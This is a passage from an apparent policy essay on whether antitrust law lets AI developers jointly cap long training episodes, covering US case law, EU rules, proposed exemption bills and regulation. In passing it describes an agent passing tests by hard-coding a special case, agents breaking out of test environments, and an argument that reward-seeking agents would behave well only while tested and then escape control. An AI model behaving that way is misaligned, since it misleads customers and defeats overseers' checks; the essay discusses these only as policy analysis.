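Felstead's account of output restrictions covers limits on development as well as sales, so it could include this cap. O'Keefe (2021) takes a narrower view in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a working paper from what is now the Institute for Law & AI. He argues that courts worry about companies that sell less of a product to charge more for it, and that refusing to make an unsafe product at all does not have that effect. This distinction only partly helps the three developers, because they would still sell agents for long jobs. Those agents might be worse, and charging the same price for a worse product harms customers much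 as a price increase would.

The developers would prefer to call the cap a safety standard, which courts usually judge by the rule of reason. The Supreme Court considered such a standard in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A private association, whose fire safety code many American states and cities adopted, was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited some 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Court refused to shield Allied Tube, one of the steel pipe makers, from antitrust liability. It said that an agreement on a standard is implicitly an agreement not to make certain products. But it added that safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the process prevents members with commercial interests from biasing the result.

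A cap that three companies negotiated among themselves would fail the second condition. It would also be hard to defend as expert judgement, because researchers disagree about whether long outcome-rewarded episodes are dangerous and nobody has good evidence that 100 actions is the right limit. The cap looks most like a third kind of restraint, a limit on innovation, because the companies would stop competing to improve one technique.

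A maximum rate at which agents may break out of a test environment would be easier to defend, if an independent body set it and developers could choose how to meet it. Developers could still compete to find the best training method, including long-horizon outcome-rewarded training if they could make it safe enough. This rule would not satisfy people who think the method itself is dangerous.

### The safety defence that failed

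The developers' most natural argument is that unrestrained competition in this technique could get people killed. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Soc. of Professional Engineers v. U.S.* (1978). The National Society of Professional Engineers had a code of ethics that barred its members from competing on price for engineering work. The society argued that low bids would tempt engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided that competition is good, and judges could not make an exception for dangerous products.

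Quinn (1980), in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*, a legal brief for engineers, stressed that the ruling only stopped the society from forbidding its members to bid for work and did not force anyone to bid. By the same reasoning, the law would not force any developer to use outcome rewards.

The Court rejected a similar defence in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, which wanted them in order to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists said they were protecting the quality of care. The Court answered, in effect, that they could not withhold what customers wanted because they thought informed customers would choose badly. A business that knows how an AI agent was trained and still wants it for long jobs is in much the same position as the insurers.

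The developers can then defend the limit only by its benefits to their own customers. The agent in the earlier billing example passed its tests by adding a special case for one date. A customer could easily miss that trick, while the developer is much more likely to know how often its agents use such tricks. A shared limit might therefore make the whole industry's agents more trustworthy, and customers might buy more of them. Courts accept this kind of benefit to competition. But the plaintiff would reply that the developers could publish their episode lengths and cheating rates instead, and let customers decide.

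A court might give no weight to the cap's main purpose, which is to protect people who never bought an agent. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to arguments about catastrophic risks, because those fall mostly on outsiders, but he does not expect judges to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry.

### Carmakers who held back pollution controls

The closest American case to a limit on technology never went to trial. In the 1950s and 1960s, the federal government encouraged American carmakers to work together on devices to reduce exhaust fumes. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued, alleging that they had used this cooperation to delay the devices since as early as 1953. Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy* reported that the suit named General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association as defendants, and seven smaller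 manufacturers as co-conspirators. According to the ruling on the settlement, *United States v. Automobile*, the government accused them of eliminating competition in the research, development, manufacture and installation of the devices, and in buying patents from outsiders.

The companies settled that autumn without admitting guilt or paying a fine. The settlement barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to take a joint position before regulators on emission and safety standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). People who later sued over air pollution relied on a 1955 patent-sharing agreement and other acts of delay. They conceded that they would not prove any specific delay, according to the ruling in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle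 Air Pollution*.

The case shows that the government will treat an agreement to hold back technology as an antitrust matter even when officials encouraged the companies to cooperate, so informal encouragement from the White House would be poor protection for three AI developers. The case does not establish that such an agreement is illegal, because it ended in a settlement, which binds no other court.

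Unlike the carmakers, who held back technology that would have protected the public, the developers would be holding back a method that they think endangers it. Most people would find that far easier to forgive, but under *Professional Engineers* an American court may have little room to consider the difference.

### Four ways to arrange the cap

Felstead assesses the four versions of Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's pausing scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily, each sign a contract with a shared auditor, sign a contract with one another, or be required to pause by law. A binding law solves the antitrust problem because a company that obeys it is not conspiring with anyone. O'Keefe proposes another private route, a professional code for engineers. The table applies these private routes to the cap.

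| Arrangement | Agreement between rivals? | Likely test in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer caps its own episodes, for its own reasons | No, unless other evidence connects the decisions | None |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | A court could infer one | Uncertain |
| The three sign a contract with one another | Yes | Quite possibly the per se rule |
| Engineers adopt the cap in a professional code | Yes, between the engineers | Arguably the rule of reason |

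In the voluntary version of the scheme, developers face public pressure to pause when a rival's model fails its tests, but none has promised to. Those that pause also stop publishing related research. A developer could cap the length of its training episodes in the same way after another company's agents broke out of a test environment. A record of its own analysis would be good evidence that it decided alone. But it could also lift the cap whenever it liked.

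Under a shared-auditor arrangement, each developer promises the auditor that it will pause if its own model or a rival's fails. The promise to pause when a rival fails causes the legal problem, because one company's failure then reduces another's output. Courts can still find a common plan behind separate contracts, as the film distributors learned. Felstead thinks that independent tests which leave the auditor no discretion would help the developers argue for review under the rule of reason. They could lower the risk further if each company capped its episodes only when its own agents failed. But they would lose most of the coordination, and a developer whose agents passed could keep training as before while its rivals stopped.

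**A contract between the three companies** would give each the most assurance that its rivals will comply, but it would also give a plaintiff the easiest case. The contract would prove that the companies agreed, and its clauses on monitoring and penalties would show exactly what they agreed to restrict.

O'Keefe suggests that AI engineers, rather than their employers, could agree to a professional code against building unsafe AI. Courts have allowed professions somewhat more freedom than other businesses. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the Supreme Court struck down a schedule of minimum fees for lawyers, but added in a footnote that it might treat some professional rules differently from ordinary business agreements. It did so in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), a case about a dentists' code that restricted advertisements for low prices. Because patients find it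 hard to judge dental work, the restrictions might have protected them from misleading claims. The Court therefore required a full examination under the rule of reason, and the dentists eventually won.

O'Keefe derives three conditions for a code from these cases. A professional body must adopt it, it must not directly affect prices or the level of output, and it must correct a market failure, such as customers' inability to tell whether an AI system is safe. He points out that engineers already work under such codes. For example, the engineers' society has advised that a member could not write software that understates a power generator's pollution.

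O'Keefe claims only that there is a reasonable argument for judging his proposal under the rule of reason, and does not predict that it would survive. In his closest medical precedent, *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), a federal appeals court applied that rule to a code that discouraged doctors from working with chiropractors. The association said it was defending scientific medicine, but it still lost at a second trial in 1987 and on appeal in 1990, partly because it had not shown that it needed a boycott to protect patients.

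The episode cap fits O'Keefe's conditions less well than the general ban on unsafe AI that he had in mind, because a precise limit on one technique looks more like a product decision than an ethical rule. His argument also relies on engineers having no financial interest in the ethical code, but many engineers at frontier developers own shares in their employers. If the companies organised the code themselves, a court could treat it as an agreement among them.

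### Why the research act does not help

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government in advance pays only actual damages if it loses an antitrust suit. Rivals could probably use the act to develop safety tests together or to study whether MONA works on real programming tasks.

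The act does not protect agreements that restrict how members market, distribute or provide their products, unless an exception applies. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives this exclusion as the reason a coordinated pause falls outside the act. The act also excludes most agreements that restrict a member's other research, except where the venture needs them to protect confidential information. This second exclusion covers a cap on how each company trains its own models, even if the developers argue that the cap restricts training and not the supply of products.

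The developers might try to set the limit through a standards organisation instead, because a 2004 amendment extended the act's protection to these bodies. But the amendment does not protect the companies that take part, so they could still face the per se rule and treble damages.

### The European rule and its exception

European competition law also applies to American developers with customers in the European Union. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, note that fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and that private claims can cost far more than the fine. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit production or technical development. It also covers concerted practices, in which companies knowingly replace competition with cooperation without reaching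 a full agreement.

The European Commission used this rule against German carmakers in July 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue. From 2009 to 2014 they coordinated the size of their cars' AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel between refills, and exchanged information about how much AdBlue the cars would use. This assured each company that its rivals would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although all of them had the technology to do so. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros, and spared Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel, but it told the companies that some of their cooperation was lawful, such as agreeing on a standard filler neck for the tanks.

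An agreed limit on training episodes is also a limit on technical development, so the three developers would probably need the exception in Article 101(3). They would have to prove four things:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- The restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
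- The companies still compete over a substantial part of the market.

American courts have no equivalent list, and the Commission has counted benefits to society that would be hard to use in an American case. In 1999 it approved an agreement between washing machine manufacturers with more than 90% of the European market. They had promised to stop making or importing the least efficient machines, which plainly restricted output. The Commission found that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills. It also estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. Under its 2023 guidelines, such collective benefits count if the people who receive them overlap substantially with the product's customers. A catastrophe would harm an AI company's customers along with everyone else, so the developers could reasonably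 argue that their agreement meets this condition.

The developers would struggle more with the evidence. The washing machine companies could measure how much electricity each model used, while the developers would have to rely on small experiments, such as those with MONA, and on incidents with several possible causes. To show that the cap was indispensable, they would have to explain why better monitoring or a rule about results would not be enough. They would also have to judge for themselves whether the agreement was lawful, because since 2004 companies have not been able to get an agreement approved in advance by notifying it to the Commission. The Commission's current leadership may be hard to persuade. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported in September 2026 that Europe's top competition official sees competition as a protection against AI's dangers.

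### Whether the law or the fear of it stops cooperation

Many antitrust specialists think companies can already do a good deal together. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of specialists considered rivals who slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a special exemption, and the most common view was that existing law could handle such cases but that guidance from the agencies would be useful. One panellist warned that companies have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another objected to weighing safety against competition at all, citing *Professional Engineers*. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

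This view is most convincing for joint testing and for warnings about dangerous behaviour, which do not stop anyone from making or selling anything. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and no antitrust case appears to have followed. The view is much less convincing for the cap. Several panellists expected the rule of reason to handle legitimate cooperation, but a court might condemn a contract between three leading developers to limit a valuable technique without applying that rule.

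Others argue that fear of a lawsuit prevents cooperation even where the companies would probably win. Suppose the three developers have 10 million subscribers between them, who each pay $240 a year. If a court finds that the cap made a year's subscription worth 5% less, the subscribers have lost $120 million and can recover three times that, or $360 million. Each developer is liable for the whole amount and generally cannot make the others pay a share. The companies would also face years of legal costs. Federal officials who approved of the cap could not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

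Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives an example of this caution. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, testified that its members had been very careful even in discussing how to detect the copying of their models, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. The article was written by people who helped develop a bill to protect such cooperation, so they have an interest in showing that the problem is serious. It acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating. A company that does not want to slow down can use antitrust risk as an excuse.

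The three developers' fear of competition law seems justified for a binding cap but exaggerated for research into whether they need one. They could pay an independent laboratory to train agents on short and long episodes, measure how often each group cheats, and publish the results. Each company could then decide on its own how to respond.

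## Whether AI developers should get an antitrust exemption

Congress could free AI developers to agree on a training limit by exempting such agreements from antitrust law. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed this in July 2026, before Amodei asked for a waiver in September. Their bill is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105), and the House has a companion bill, H.R. 9914. The Senate referred its bill to a committee, and neither chamber appears to have voted on the proposal. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

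### What the bill would allow

The bill has two exemptions. One lets companies exchange information and assistance, including software, data and staff, to deal with certain AI security risks. It resembles a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The other goes much further than that law, because it lets companies agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. Their exclusive purpose must be to reduce one or more of these risks:

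- An adversary (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) steals, copies, develops or deploys AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health.
- AI makes itself substantially harder for its developer, its users or the authorities to oversee, contain or shut down.
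- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
- Intruders could gain access to AI, either for an adversary's benefit or in a way that creates one of the other risks.

Companies that want to agree on a limit must first write to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They don't need the department's approval, and there is no waiting period. The department must keep the notice from the public and may use it only in connection with an injunction, so customers may never learn of the agreement.

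Customers who did find out could still sue. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the companies would have to prove that, more likely than not, they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a listed risk. "Exclusive" here allows "not more than an insubstantial part" of the action to serve other purposes. The bill's definition of antitrust law includes state laws that are consistent with the federal ones, so the defence should also work against most claims by state attorneys general. It would not protect the companies in the European Union.

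The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction to stop an agreement that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not prevent the injunction if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that the agreement was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall.

### Whether a cap on training episodes would qualify

In the earlier example, three developers agree not to reward outcomes in training episodes longer than 100 actions. The existing research act excludes their agreement, but this bill expressly covers limits on training.

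Loss of control is the listed risk that best fits the cap. It covers AI both during training and after release, and it includes unauthorised and deceptive activity. An agent that breaks out of its test environment to finish a task, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, is harder to contain. The developers could also cite self-improvement if they were using long episodes to train automated AI researchers. Ordinary reward hacking fits less well. The agent that added a special case for one date to a billing program misled its customer, but it did not stop anyone from inspecting it or switching it off.

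The companies would have to prove why they made the agreement, but not that long outcome-rewarded episodes cause loss of control or that 100 actions is the right limit. This standard suits a field with limited evidence, where the best experiments on the alternative used small tasks and a grid game. But a judge might doubt that companies gave up a valuable method purely for safety if they had very little evidence that it was dangerous.

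The exclusive-purpose test would be the main difficulty. Shorter episodes are cheaper, and a developer whose agents do badly on long jobs gains if its rivals stop improving theirs. Plaintiffs would search the companies' internal messages for either motive. One email welcoming the savings might count as insubstantial, but a board paper about protecting market share would seriously weaken their case for an exemption.

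The test's wording is also ambiguous. It refers to the part of the *action* that serves other purposes, so a court might examine the terms of the agreement more closely than the motives behind it. The cap alone would then pass fairly easily, but the three companies could lose the exemption if they also agreed on a common release date for their next agents.

An Attorney General who opposed the cap could argue that it increased the listed risks without disputing the companies' motives. The obvious argument is that holding back American developers makes Chinese AI a greater threat. The government could challenge a rule requiring process rewards with OpenAI's argument that scoring a model's reasoning teaches it to hide bad intentions. If a court agreed, it could stop the arrangement, but the companies would keep their defence against claims for damages.

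The bill would therefore reduce, but not remove, the legal risk of a cap. In the earlier example, the developers' 10 million subscribers lost $120 million and could recover three times that. The table adds invented probabilities that the developers would lose the case.

| Legal position | Chance of losing | Damages if they lose | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | 70% | $360 million | $252 million |
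| With the bill's defence | 30% | $360 million | $108 million |
| With the defence and no tripling of damages | 30% | $120 million | $36 million |

The last row is based on the research act's limit on damages for ventures that give notice. Schiff and Banks's bill also requires notice but does not reduce damages. Under the bill, the companies would still have to pay to defend themselves, which could be expensive because a dispute over their purpose might have to go to trial.

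### The lawsuit of 18 September

Some subscribers have already sued, although no developer has announced a binding limit. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for northern California. Huamani reports that they want to represent paying subscribers to these services nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this will reduce the value of a subscription.

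The complaint relies largely on public statements. It argues that most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other three developers replied in support. It also traces the plan to the employees' July statement, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they don't object if the companies ask the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements.

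The plaintiffs weaken some of their own evidence by accepting that companies may lobby. The July statement was a request to the US government, and American law generally protects competitors who lobby together. The September replies are more useful to the plaintiffs, particularly Altman's remark that progress should be slower, but they set no rate, date or method. The companies' next actions don't look much like a shared plan either, since OpenAI and Anthropic delayed different work at different times. The plaintiffs would also struggle to show that their subscriptions had become worse.

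The court does not appear to have ruled on any of this by early December, including whether the four can represent other subscribers.

The bill would probably not have protected the companies if it had been law in September. They could have used the exemption for joint limits only after telling the Justice Department about a specific restriction, and the public replies contained none. Their natural defence is that they never agreed to anything. If they agreed to cap training episodes and described the cap to the department in writing, they could hardly deny the agreement, so they would depend on the exemption.

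### What the companies asked for

In September Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging", but the waiver he described was narrower than the bill. He thought it would help if the government mediated between the companies or at least enabled them to talk, which would require "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would let companies discuss the dangers of long-horizon training but would not protect a contract to cap episodes. It would also need an act of Congress to be reliable, because a federal agency can promise only that it won't itself sue.

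The companies have evidently asked for more than that. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes how they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. The two positions can be reconciled, because OpenAI can admit outside evaluators and publish their findings without agreeing on anything with Anthropic. It needs legal protection only if it wants to bind itself and its rivals to the same limit, and Altman did not say that OpenAI could do that safely under current law.

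### The opposition in Washington

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. He expects them to collude and stifle competition.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, gave a fuller version of this objection at Georgetown University on 15 September. Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson did not name Anthropic and said he was giving his personal opinion. He was suspicious because AI companies were asking for regulation and an exemption at the same time. He argued that regulation would make it harder for new companies to enter the market, and that the exemption would then let the established ones stop competing with each other. "Moat-digging" expresses the same idea, since business people call anything that protects a company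 from competitors a moat.

Ferguson's argument is stronger against an exemption combined with expensive regulation than against an exemption alone. If three developers voluntarily cap the length of their training episodes, a newcomer can keep using long ones and sell better agents, which is one reason the developers might not want a cap. But if the three also persuaded Congress to impose expensive rules on everyone, they could compete less with each other without worrying much about new competitors.

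The administration also values the rivalry between American developers for its own sake. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, called it a blessing that at least five frontier developers keep overtaking one another, and said antitrust enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI. He spoke in March, before the summer's incidents. An administration with these views has little reason to support an exemption, but it may not be eager to sue either, so private plaintiffs are the more likely threat.

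Trump has supported some shared safety measures. At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the accord also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Such measures don't require any company to develop or sell less, so the administration can encourage them while opposing an antitrust exemption for a slowdown.

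Some critics who want stricter control of AI companies also distrust the request. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They propose a structure for safety talks that the companies could use until Washington has better leadership.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower race, the company was in the lead, about to go public, and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A market leader has the most to gain from an agreement that stops its rivals from trying to overtake it. Even if Amodei is sincere, this is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set the limit.

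### Guidance instead of an exemption

Most of the antitrust specialists who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November preferred guidance to an exemption, and several suggested using existing procedures. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can give a similar advisory opinion. One specialist wanted "prompt (!)" replies, which is a fair request because AI models change every few months. The agencies have promised fast replies before. In March 2020 they said they would answer within seven days when companies wanted to cooperate on the response to the pandemic.

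The specialists preferred guidance for two main reasons. An agency can easily amend or withdraw its advice, whereas they expected Congress to write a rigid rule that new technology could soon make obsolete. They also thought guidance would be somewhat less exposed to politics, although one regretted having so little confidence in today's agencies. Another specialist conceded that without an exemption, fear of lawsuits might discourage useful cooperation, but did not think this justified a special law. A different respondent wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly because developers had shown that their incentives would not keep people safe. At least one favoured a formal exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope.

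The agencies were already considering new guidance for all industries. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They then opened a joint inquiry into a replacement and took comments from 23 February to 24 April 2026, according to one submission, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026). They do not appear to have issued new guidelines since. The Chamber's specialists were still asking for guidance on AI nearly seven months after the comment period closed.

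Guidance would be most useful for work that is probably legal already. For example, a favourable letter could reassure three developers who want to pay for a joint study of short and long training episodes. The antitrust lawyer Miller points to several existing routes for joint safety work, which offer different degrees of protection. But a letter about the cap would be much less reassuring, because others could still sue and the department could change its position. The companies also might not get one, given the administration's view of their request.

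### Cartels and legal fear

An exemption for joint limits could protect an ordinary cartel. Developers spend enormous sums on computing power because each fears falling behind, so they could save money by agreeing to do less. They might also believe that doing less is safer. The exclusive-purpose test is meant to separate these motives, but a company that has both can easily leave the commercial one out of its records.

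Parts of the bill needlessly increase this danger. Its ban on boycotts, price-fixing and dividing up markets applies only to the exemption for sharing information. The exemption for joint limits allows agreements that restrict AI development, without specifying whose. Google sells computing power to other AI developers. It could agree with its rivals to stop supplying a company that refuses to shorten its training episodes, and claim that this reduced the risk of losing control. A court might reject that claim, but the bill's text does not rule out such an agreement.

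Because the notices are secret, the Justice Department would be the main check on such agreements. By July 2026, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward had taken direct charge of the Antitrust Division without a formal announcement, which worried observers (Law360, *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*). An administration could use its power over injunctions to reward companies it liked and obstruct those it disliked.

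The harm from legal fear is harder to measure, because nobody can count the agreements that companies never made. The best evidence is the Frontier Model Forum's testimony about its members' caution over the copying of their models. This testimony supports an exemption for sharing information, which carries a fairly small risk of a cartel, more strongly than it supports an exemption for joint limits. No developer appears to have published a specific limit that it would sign if the law allowed it, and Meta refused to slow down for reasons that an exemption would not change. An exemption for joint limits might therefore not lead to any agreement.

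Guidance cannot remove the antitrust obstacle to a binding cap, though. Three developers that wanted to give up long-horizon outcome-rewarded training together would need either an exemption or a law that imposed the limit. Congress could make the exemption much safer by publishing the notices with technical secrets removed, ending each agreement after a year unless the companies justify it again, and banning boycotts under both exemptions. Customers and rivals could then examine the reasons for a cap, and evaluators could check whether it had made agents any less likely to escape their test environments. To offset the extra exposure, Congress could limit damages to actual losses for companies that gave proper notice.

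Even the improved version would let the companies choose the limit and would bind only those that signed. The legal speed limits that Amodei proposed in November would cover the whole industry, so companies would need no exemption and a developer like Meta could not refuse to take part.

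## Regulation, and whether a limit on training could be checked

If a law barred every frontier developer in a country from long-horizon outcome-rewarded training, no company would lose customers or researchers to a domestic rival that still used it. The developers would not need an antitrust exemption to obey the law, but some antitrust risk would remain if it left the details to them. If companies met privately to decide how many actions make a long episode, they would be making their own agreement, so the regulator should set that number.

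Such a law would still affect some companies more than others. A developer that had already trained good agents could keep selling them while a newcomer could not train any. Developers abroad could continue this kind of training, although a government can require companies to follow a limit if they want to sell in its market. An American company might also challenge the law as a restriction on speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but a rule about how a company trains a model looks more like a restriction on conduct than on publishing code.

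The law would also have to define what it forbids, and inspectors would have to be able to detect violations. Otherwise only the careful companies would obey, and they would again be holding back alone.

### A ban on long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, makes the proposal closest to a legal limit on this training. It argues that governments should forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the one it expects to best serve a given goal over a long period. Agents trained by long-horizon reinforcement learning are the main example.

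Cohen and colleagues start from an agent whose objective is to maximise its reward. People can withhold the reward, so an agent that can remove them from control has a strong incentive to do so. Tests are unlikely to reveal this, because an agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until it has passed, and nobody can safely offer it a real chance to escape. They therefore argue that the law has to apply before anyone builds the agent. They would also make reporting mandatory and control the resources developers need.

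The proposed ban has no numerical threshold. It would cover a system trained with enough resources that it might have dangerous capabilities. On the Center for AI Policy Podcast in September 2024, Michael Cohen, the paper's lead author, suggested listing the capabilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimating what computing power and training could produce them. He called computing power a crude measure. The limits he mentioned, "10 to the 20 something" operations and perhaps "10 to the 30 something", barely narrow down where a threshold would be.

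Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people, since he expects them to act no more competently than people do. Frontier agents are harder to classify because they combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Cohen called the chatbots of 2024 an "unholy hybrid", technically reinforcement learners but strong mainly because they imitated human text. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, so the ban would apply more clearly to their agents now.

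It is less clear how long a "long" horizon is. The agent that repaired a billing program in 300 actions might have taken a few hours. In an earlier design of Cohen's, an agent talks with a person in a sealed room, and the episode ends before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside can affect its reward. The design suggests that it is better to judge an episode by whether the agent could get more reward by influencing the outside world than by its length in hours. By that standard, an hour-long episode with internet access could be more dangerous than a week-long one in a sealed simulation. Cohen admits that the sealed room would be inconvenient for some commercial uses.

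Cohen accepts that the ban would inevitably stop some harmless and useful agents, and thinks better research on which agents would try to escape could reduce the number. A more direct objection is that tests have revealed a good deal so far, since OpenAI's agents broke out of test environments in 2026 and the company found out. Cohen answers that such tests could work for years and then fail as soon as an agent recognised one. The incidents don't settle the question, because nobody knows which agents behaved well only because they had recognised a test.

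Cohen agrees with Anthropic that restraint puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. In the abstract of his talk *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) lists three ways to reduce the danger: making agents pessimistic, having them imitate people, and training them to be short-sighted, as MONA does. All three appear to make a system less capable, and he concludes that countries will need to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom.

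### A limit on how long agents act alone

Another proposal would regulate what agents do and leave their training unrestricted. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that training compute is a poor guide to an agent's danger, because much of its planning ability comes from computation it performs while working. He would limit the number of actions an agent may take before a person has to intervene. In the simplest version, agents may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk.

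A developer would file with a regulator the actions its agent may take, the longest sequence of actions it may take without supervision, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. If several agents work together, their actions would be counted together. The agent would count its actions and, at the limit, either stop or continue under a person's supervision.

The evidence would be hard to collect. If an agent had only ten possible actions at each step, there would be 10^100 sequences of 100 actions, so tests could cover almost none of them. A capable planner also chooses its actions deliberately, so it might find a dangerous sequence that the testers missed. Osogami presents the scheme as a baseline for further research. He has no solution for agents that happen to cooperate without a common controller, and concedes that a malicious company could find loopholes.

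A developer could train an agent on episodes of 300 actions and still obey this rule by selling it with a limit of 100. But the developer would have less reason to pay for long-horizon training if no customer could let the agent work that long. The limit would also be easier to check than a training rule, because an agent at work leaves traces on other people's computers. Agents that the developer used for its own research would leave fewer such traces, so they would need separate inspection.

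### What European law reaches

The European Union's AI Act already covers training methods, but mainly by requiring developers to describe them. The developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained the model, including its main design choices and what it designed the model to optimise for. The Commission's AI Office can ask to see the documentation.

Developers of models that pose a systemic risk have further duties, such as testing, reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. Osogami explains that the Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, the number of operations is 6 times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.6 × 10^25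 operations.

The Act sets no limit on episode length or outcome rewards. However, if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission might ask a developer to retrain an agent with shorter episodes, though it would need good evidence that the long episodes had caused the risk.

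The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign promise to assess several risks, including loss of control, and to continue developing a model, or release it, only if they find its risks acceptable. But the company makes the first assessment, so a developer that considers its long-horizon training safe can continue. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

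### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. A state could therefore go further than Congress, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, could try to limit how they train models.

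The FRONTIER Act began as a bill about transparency. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a forerunner, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk reports and pay licensed private auditors to check that they complied. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version of FRONTIER, which added incident reports and put heavier duties on larger developers. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version still has no binding federal safety standards.

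Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wrote that only legislation could require them everywhere.

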